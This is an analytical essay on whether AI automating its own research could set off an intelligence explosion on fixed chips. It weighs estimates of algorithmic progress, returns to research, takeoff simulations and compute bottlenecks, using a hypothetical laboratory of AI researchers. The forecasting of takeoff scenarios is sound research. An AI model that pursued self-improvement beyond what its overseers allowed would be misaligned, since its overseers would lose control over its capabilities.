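Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) makes a more detailed case that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine of similar size and experience could be on about 10 watts of power. If so, engineers who matched the brain would already have made most of the possible improvements, and a very fast takeoff would be unlikely. Much of the argument concerns the energy needed to process a bit and move it along a wire. Critics replied that Cannell's minimum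 energy for wires isn't a physical limit, because existing cables can carry a bit the same distance with far less energy.

The dispute about energy matters much less to a laboratory that can't get new chips than to people who design them. The laboratory needs to know how many operations a task requires, but physics only sets a minimum for the energy each operation takes. Cannell's claim that the brain also learns about as much as possible from its experience is more relevant, but nobody knows the best possible learning algorithm, so we can't tell how close the brain comes to it.

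### Measuring past gains

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training time needed to match its loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. A faster chip shortens training time even if the algorithm stays the same, so the fall in computing power needed may differ from the fall in training time.

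A similar case shows how much the difference can matter. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, which is 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---:|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
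| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code that uses the hardware better | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

A laboratory with fixed chips can't benefit from the first factor, which leaves a 100-fold gain. If it can't get better data either, the gain is 12.5-fold over seven years, or a factor of about 1.4 per year.

Forecasters usually rely on broader estimates than this. The best known comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a scaling law like the one above to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, but let N and D count for more each year as algorithms improve. For example, if parameters and tokens each count for twice as much every 16 months, the computing power needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to about 14 months. People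 usually round this estimate to a threefold gain each year.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured AI models by the length of software task they can complete 50% of the time, instead of by their loss. A task's length is the time a human would need to do it. To isolate the effect of computing power, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share the same algorithms. They combined this comparison with a theoretical model and estimated a gain of about 3.5 times a year.

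Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and guessed that the true figure is about 10 times a year. The ranges in the table come from that review.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 59,000 |
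| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | 280,000 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10 billion |

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues left out post-training, while the guess of 10 includes it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to reason through problems step by step, and it has produced large gains in recent years. The higher figure is partly a judgement, because companies publish very little about how much computing power they use for post-training.

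The estimated rate of progress also depends on the choice of test. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computing power needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while for 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months. Small samples can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain (5¹²) in a year.

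The statistical methods also introduce errors. Anson Ho and colleagues assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any one time, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

Even a perfect measurement of past progress would not show how much room remains. If researchers made algorithms 3,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, the algorithms of 2012 had room for at least a 3,000-fold improvement, but those of 2023 might have room for another 3,000-fold improvement or for very little.

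### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gains in efficiency. They started from a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which they attribute to Ho and colleagues. If many small inventions each contributed a little, replacing a modern model's parts with the old ones should make it thousands of times less efficient.

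They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all current language models use. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, and the method for tracking word order. Most of the replacements changed the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

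The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate results implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was only 7.9. The researchers then included published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

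Their explanation is that some inventions save more computing power as models get larger. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as computing power grew. To match the Transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower loss, which takes a larger training run to reach. By contrast, a Transformer with older parts improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

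The other invention of this kind was a better way of dividing computing power between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that size and data should grow together. The new rule saved little computing power in small training runs but more in larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10²² operations:

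| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---:|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

A 3,360-fold gain is about 11.7 doublings, and the first two changes account for 10.4 of them, or 88%. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same eleven years of inventions yield only about a 20-fold gain.

This means that measured progress can continue after invention stops. Suppose developers adopt a new type of network and never improve it, and its advantage over the old type doubles whenever computing power grows tenfold. After three tenfold increases, a forecaster who compares the models with the old type will report an extra eightfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The measured gain depends on which older network the forecaster chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of modern mixture-of-experts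 models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

If a laboratory's training runs can't grow, it gets the whole benefit of an invention when it adopts it. A laboratory at 2023 scale might still gain a factor of several hundred if its AI researchers found something that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. But only one invention in eleven years was that large, and the gains from everything else in the table multiply to less than ten.

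The exact numbers are uncertain. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the results for 2023 extrapolate to about 100,000 times as many. Better settings might also have made the LSTMs more competitive, since people have spent far more effort tuning Transformers. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the two growth rates by 25%.

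Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. Researchers who knew their computing power would never grow might look for methods that make better use of what they have, and AI researchers on a fixed cluster would have strong reason to do so.

### Counting data as an algorithm

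GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's review concludes that better data and inventions that save more computing power at larger scale both play an important part, though Anson Ho isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers. On the role of data, the review draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which criticises forecasters for using "algorithmic progress" to mean everything that computing power doesn't explain.

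In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

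Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 44, but changing both together produced a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Separate gains also did not simply multiply in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Whether better data counts as self-improvement depends on where it comes from. A program that picks out the most useful pages from text the laboratory already has counts as a better algorithm, but paying doctors and lawyers to write new examples is buying a resource. The amounts spent on such data are large; Surge AI, a company that sells it, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A laboratory that could get no new data would lose the part of the trend that comes from buying it.

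Training on text written by another model, known as distillation, is harder to classify. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, a larger model, and its training took about 3% as much computing power. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold comes from leaving out the computing power used to train BERT. A laboratory can use distillation to make copies of its best model that need less computing power, which lets it run more AI researchers. It can't improve its best model in the same way, because it has no larger model to copy from.

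Patel and Han's result may not hold for the largest models. Bad text takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Data may also be becoming less important. In 2025, Millidge saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, such as new optimisers and larger changes to model design.

### Parts with a known ceiling

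The room for improvement is easier to estimate for some parts of an AI system than for the whole. A kernel is a routine that carries out a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, even the most intelligent designer could make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues use this example to explain why AI might speed up its own development for a while and then stall.

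The precision of the numbers can be lowered only so far, because a number needs at least one bit. Suppose the example laboratory runs its AI researchers with 8-bit numbers and kernels that run at half the maximum speed. Perfect kernels would double the number of researchers. One-bit numbers would multiply it by eight at most, and only if the chips could process them eight times as fast and the researchers worked just as well. Together, the two changes could take the laboratory from 10,000 researchers to 160,000. To run more, it would need each researcher to do the same work with fewer operations.

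One can estimate the total room by making a list of this kind, with the current efficiency and ceiling of each part. The list will have gaps, because nobody knows a useful ceiling for the design of the network or the way it learns, and a very large gain would have to come from these. Byrnes estimates that changes to them, apart from the Transformer itself, made training less than 10 times more efficient between 2018 and early 2026. That might mean that little room is left, or that people are slow to find improvements.

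### Applying the trend to a fixed budget

The usual mistake is to assume that a laboratory with fixed computing power will progress as fast as developers did when computing power was growing. At 3 times a year, the example laboratory's algorithms would become 243 times more efficient in five years. But developers achieved that rate while the computing power behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and part of the measured improvement came from running the same inventions at a larger scale.

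Some of the gains that companies report would also not occur if nobody added chips. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, the figure drops to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might report this 1.5-fold gain as algorithmic progress, but it has only recovered what it lost by expanding. A laboratory that kept its old cluster would have stayed at 60%.

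A better starting point is the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, excluding its one very large invention, the Transformer. Balancing model size and data multiplied efficiency by 3.7, and the other changes multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of 9.6. That is about 1.2 times a year from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5 if all of it came after 2017. Five years at these rates would make the laboratory between three and seven times more efficient, not 243 times. Another invention as important as the Transformer would multiply that by hundreds, but the record gives no basis for predicting when one will come.

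These lower rates could still be too high or too low for AI researchers on a fixed cluster. People made the past gains while their numbers and experiment compute were growing, and the laboratory would have no extra chips for experiments. But 10,000 AI researchers might find in months what took the whole field years.

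## Working out whether gains speed up or die away

Suppose the 10,000 AI researchers do find in months what took the whole field years. Their next improvements could come faster still, because better algorithms let the laboratory run more researchers on the same chips. They could also come more slowly, because the easy improvements have gone. Most attempts to work out which effect wins start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

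rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. These letters have different meanings in the scaling law. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the algorithms get better.

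Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays the same, so the growth rate falls as A rises, as long as β is above zero. This is normal in industry. Cunningham and colleagues point out that everything from farming to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily.

At the example laboratory, by contrast, the number of AI researchers doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency does. L therefore grows in proportion to A, and we can put A in its place:

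growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15% if β = 0.4 and lowers it by about 13% if β = 0.8.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so growth speeds up when r is above 1. To see why this is the same r as before, suppose people do the research and efficiency grows at a steady rate. The rise in L^λ must then cancel the fall in A^(−β). If research labour doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, then λ × 1 = β × 1.5, and r is 1.5. So we can estimate r by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research effort, without knowing λ or β.

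But how strongly growth speeds up depends on λ as well as r. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When r is 2, that is 0.71 times as long if λ is 1, and 0.90 times as long if λ is 0.3.

### The same gain at three speeds

Suppose the example laboratory's algorithms can improve by at most 64-fold, or six doublings, and the first doubling takes six months. The table shows three ways progress could go from there. The values of r assume that λ is 1.

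| Each doubling takes, relative to the last | r | Sixth doubling | All six doublings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 times as long | 1.5 | 2 months | 22 months |
| Equally long | 1 | 6 months | 36 months |
| 1.25 times as long | 0.76 | 18 months | 68 months |

The value of r affects only how long the gain takes, so in every case the total gain is 64-fold and the laboratory finishes with 640,000 AI researchers on its original 10,000 chips.

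The three cases would also be hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling finishes after 10.8 months if progress is speeding up, 12 months if it is steady and 13.5 months if it is slowing down. Current estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect these differences.

The starting speed can matter more than r. If the slowing laboratory's first doubling took one month instead of six, it would complete all six doublings in about 11 months, half the time the accelerating laboratory takes in the table.

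### Estimating r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r may well be high enough for progress to accelerate on fixed chips once AI does all the research. They relied heavily on a study by Epoch AI, which estimated r for several kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the study, notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare and warns that the simple model can overstate the case for runaway growth.

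The best data come from computer vision, according to Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In that field, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted this figure step by step for the situation they wanted to study, in which AI does the research and computing power stays fixed:

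| Step | r after this step |
|---|---:|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't explore larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment shows how rough these steps are. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of ability and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI's estimate was 9 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16. They end with a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

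The first adjustment doubles the result, from 0.6 to 1.2. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubling whenever an improvement is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers. They estimate from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity that doubling training efficiency counts as about two of these doublings, because it makes the AI researchers more capable.

They also give a separate estimate of r, between 1 and 2, for improvements that only make AI cheaper to run. This estimate leaves out the last three reductions in the table, which would bring it down to between 0.3 and 0.6. So if these figures are roughly right, progress won't speed up just because the laboratory can run more copies of the same researcher; the copies must also get better at research.

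### Simulating a takeoff

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to simulate what happens after AI fully automates AI research. They imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. Three assumptions drive most of the results:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
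| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |

The company gets 900 times as much research labour, but in the middle case its software improves only eight times as fast, because the AI researchers duplicate each other's work and have no extra chips for experiments. A simple economic model and surveys of human researchers suggested speed-ups of about 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value, partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

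They also assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the best possible algorithm. In the middle case, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

The most speculative assumption is how much room there is for improvement. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate the research takes 10²⁸ operations and that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴. This leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people, or anywhere from 100-fold to a million-fold once they allow for uncertainty. They then add room for a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold improvement beyond human learning.

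They got this second range by listing ways an AI could learn more efficiently than a person and multiplying the possible gains. The largest gain comes from data. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than a language model of that size would need for efficient training. Correcting this imbalance might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Other gains come from studying only relevant subjects, having better teaching materials, and escaping biological constraints such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain.

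The product of the highest guesses was about 10¹⁴, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10¹⁰, partly because some gains might overlap. Even that may be too high, since Gundlach and colleagues, and Patel and Han, measured real improvements and found that the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains. Skalse would presumably reject most of this second range, since it requires the brain to be very far from optimal. Without that range, the room for improvement would be between 100-fold and a million-fold, or about 7 to 20 doublings, which is still a lot for a laboratory with fixed chips.

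The simulation gave these odds, which Davidson and Houlden describe as a rough guide:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

"Three years' worth" means as much progress as AI made in three recent years from better software and more computing power combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software. With computing power fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so the company must make six years' worth of software progress in one year.

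The 60% figure is not the chance that progress keeps accelerating, because a company whose software improved six times as fast as before, with no further acceleration, would also make three years' worth of progress in one year. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, the chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold is about 60%. Making ten years' worth of progress in one year without further acceleration requires a 20-fold speed-up, and the chance of starting at that speed or above is about 17%. The simulation's odds are almost the same, so they mostly reflect a guess about how much faster research becomes on the day AI takes it over, and provide little evidence about whether acceleration would sustain itself.

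### The time each round takes

In the fastest version of the 64-fold example, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last. If efficiency had no limit and this pattern continued forever, all the doublings would take a total of 30 months (6 ÷ 0.2). The first six take 22 months, and infinitely many more would fit into the remaining eight. Efficiency would pass every finite level before month 30, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

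A model with no limit on efficiency can still be useful, because it may describe growth well until efficiency nears a real limit. But Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such models make singularities look too easy. They treat improvement as continuous, whereas an AI has to finish making a better AI before that AI can start work. Ord compares this to feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away. The sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because it takes that long to travel back to the microphone.

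Ord proves that growth in steps reaches a singularity only if it meets two conditions. Efficiency must grow without limit as the number of rounds increases, and the times taken by all the rounds must add up to a finite total. The second condition requires the time per round to approach zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on shorten too slowly for their total to be finite, so there is no singularity however much the AI gains in each round.

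A falling doubling time is therefore not enough. Suppose every round takes six months, and efficiency doubles in the first round, rises fourfold in the second and rises 16-fold in the third. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. This is much faster than exponential growth, but efficiency is still finite after any finite number of years. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so the r in that work is not the returns to research.)

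Many improvements require a training run, which sets a minimum time per round. A training run at the example laboratory takes 100 days, or about 3.3 months. In the fastest version of the example, the fourth doubling takes 3.1 months and the sixth takes 2, but neither could be that short if each doubling required a new training run. This minimum would raise the total for six doublings only slightly, from 22 months to about 24. With room for 20 doublings, it would raise the total from 30 months to about 70.

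The laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to train an equally good model in less time. Davidson and Houlden tested this in another version of their simulation. Each time the pace of software progress doubled, the company had to halve its training time, which used up one doubling of efficiency. This hardly changed the odds. But Ord doubts that anyone can keep shortening the rounds indefinitely. Some changes, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take only seconds, but they affect a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping.

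If the time per round reaches a minimum and each round still multiplies efficiency by the same amount, growth becomes a fast exponential, then slows as the algorithms approach their limit. This would still be strong recursive self-improvement if the limit were far away. If each round takes 100 days and doubles efficiency, a thousandfold gain takes less than three years.

Ord's result also limits what measurements can show. Whether growth will reach a singularity depends on how the process behaves at levels of efficiency nobody has reached yet, so even alarming growth rates, such as 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, don't show that it will. Ord suggests watching how the time per round changes and how much further it could fall, as well as how fast capability is growing.

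### Multiplying the effects around the loop

The simplest model assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling efficiency doubles research labour. At present AI does only part of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues trace the full loop, in which a better algorithm makes the AI more capable, the more capable AI contributes more research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms.

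They measure each effect by its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without outside help if the product of the three is above 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

In the simplest model the last two multiply to exactly 1, so the condition is that r is above 1. If AI can help with only some of the research, they multiply to less than 1, and r has to be correspondingly higher.

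These elasticities can change as AI improves. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. When the second process becomes twice as efficient, training needs 75% as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency rises by 33%. The next doubling adds 20% and the one after that adds 11%. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency can never more than double.

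Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. While it lasts, the product can be above 1, and an observer might reasonably conclude that takeoff has begun. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in speeding up the code that runs a finished model. New network designs take far more resources to test. But the large gains of the past came from inventions such as the Transformer, so a laboratory that rapidly cuts its running costs may still have no faster way to find the next such invention.

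### Putting numbers on the loop

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the loop. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency had been growing about threefold a year, and so had the number of researchers and the computing power available to them.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling the computing power used for training raises the score by about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With returns of 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep the loop going, which they put at about 15% more research productivity per point. The successive Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

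The estimate of how much productivity rises comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scored 16 points lower. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff estimated in a more recent survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so research effort rises about 1.5-fold with each doubling of efficiency, which is less than the twofold rise needed.

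Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9% is probably too high. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and making researchers more productive doesn't give them more computing power for experiments. On the other hand, the required increase depends strongly on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates from the previous section, and assumes in each case that research inputs tripled every year:

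| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Required rise in research effort per doubling of efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times (fixed scale, excluding the Transformer) | 0.37 | 6.5-fold |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1 | 2-fold |
| 10 times (Anson Ho's guess) | 2.1 | 1.4-fold |

With the highest growth rate, the observed 1.5-fold rise would already be enough for gains to speed up. But the loop is far too weak at the lowest rate, which is the most relevant to a laboratory that can't expand. The uncertainty about past progress is therefore large enough to reverse the conclusion.

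The 9% is also an average. If productivity rose to only 1.5 times its starting level over the first 12 points and then to 4 times over the last four, the average would still be 9%. But the recent gain would be 28% per point, well above what Cunningham and colleagues think the loop needs. They believe the gain per point is increasing. For one thing, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. That suggests AI labour has become much more valuable, but it also means that research inputs are growing faster. If algorithms don't improve faster as well, the returns to research are lower than 1.

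### Two sceptics

Lambert accepts that AI will speed up its own development but expects too much friction for a takeoff. Lambert says recursive self-improvement requires AI to keep producing its own successors, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert expects none of these conditions to hold, and predicts that as companies add agents and computing power, the agents will repeat more of each other's work.

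The third requirement is too strict, because growth can accelerate despite some loss. Jones's equation includes duplicated work (λ below 1) and ideas that get harder to find (β above zero), and growth still speeds up if λ is larger than β. Lambert's objection works better as a prediction that λ will fall as the number of agents rises. With β at 0.4, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.2 would reduce r from 1.5 to 0.5, and growth would start to slow.

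Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. A passage Lambert quotes supports this with the fact that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But unlike a better steam engine, which didn't create more inventors, a more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory run more AI researchers. The group could then progress faster even if each AI researcher became less productive.

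Lambert's more convincing point is that AI agents are good at improving one score at a time. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance. This fits the idea of a growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues agree that narrow progress may come first, but say it could spread. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

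Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in the end, but whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in strength. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and computing power stayed fixed, we would expect the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise steadily by about seven points a year. Even a straight line on that index could therefore represent a large gain from fixed resources.

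The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he sees no sign that progress is running away. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a smaller shortfall, a factor of just under two, but they use the fourfold productivity gain that they consider too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures over the same 16 points, the loop would need to be about four to seven times stronger, which is close to Naam's range.

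Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the answer. In August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and doubts that it matters much, because AI is improving so quickly anyway. Ord similarly warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would pack a decade of progress into each year.

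The best reply to Naam is that the loop could become several times stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate this. They calculate from older data that one more point of capability is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. They then multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers to get the effect on total research effort. The loop needs total effort to rise by 15% per point, so that share would have to be between half and all of the spending.

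The example laboratory uses 30,000 chips for experiments and 10,000 for AI researchers. If we ignore human salaries, the AI researchers' share is a quarter, and each point of capability adds between 4% and 7.5% to research effort. The laboratory could raise the share to a half by moving 10,000 chips from experiments to them. But this would strengthen the loop only if the extra AI researchers achieved at least as much as the experiments they replaced.

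## Testing whether research stalls without more computing power

Researchers usually can't predict from theory whether a change to a neural network will help, so they have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Training takes computing power, and one comparison is rarely enough. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values score slightly differently, so a small gain may be luck. A change that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one, so researchers repeat promising tests on larger models.

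Suppose training the example laboratory's main model takes 2 million chip-days, and a convincing test takes 1% as much computation, or 20,000 chip-days. The laboratory's 30,000 experiment chips can then finish 150 tests in 100 days. With 10,000 AI researchers, that is one test for every 67 researchers. If better algorithms let the laboratory run a million AI researchers on the same chips, there would be one test for every 6,700.

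The extra researchers could design each experiment more carefully, but only up to a point. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the sceptic's argument that once every experiment is as good as it can be, adding researchers can't speed up progress. On this argument, progress then slows because later ideas take more experiments to find.

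### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine. Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each equals 1 at today's level. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable and the pace is their average. If ρ is far below zero, the scarcer input limits the pace, and adding more of the other barely helps.

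When ρ is zero, the formula becomes √(K × L), and enough labour can make progress as fast as you like on fixed compute. When ρ is negative, fixed compute limits the pace of progress. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so with K at 1 the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ).

When the laboratory goes from 10,000 AI researchers to a million, L becomes 100 while K stays at 1. If ρ is −0.2, L^ρ is 100^−0.2, or about 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and 0.70^−5 is about 6, so a hundredfold rise in labour speeds up research about sixfold. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

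| ρ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |

Doubling the labour gives nearly the same speed-up in every row, so researchers could hardly distinguish a ceiling of 2 from no ceiling by studying companies whose workforce had only doubled.

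According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing, about −0.4, to argue that the need for experiments could stop a takeoff early. At that value, progress could never reach six times today's pace.

### What companies bought as chips got cheaper

For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu collected data from AI companies instead of factories. They had 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

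The method relies on the price of computing power, which fell sharply relative to researchers' wages over that decade. A company that can replace people with compute should then use far more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change that ratio. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the size of this response. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises fourfold when σ is 2 but only 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, there is a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

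Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they treated raw compute as the input. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. With that value in the formula above, a hundredfold rise in labour would make research about 35 times as fast.

They then tried counting only near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with the company's largest training runs. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model takes 100 times as much of it to train. An experiment at 1% of that model's size would then cost ten times as much as before. By this measure, companies were paying more and more for experiments they couldn't do without, rather than replacing people with cheap compute. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were exactly zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments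 rose too.

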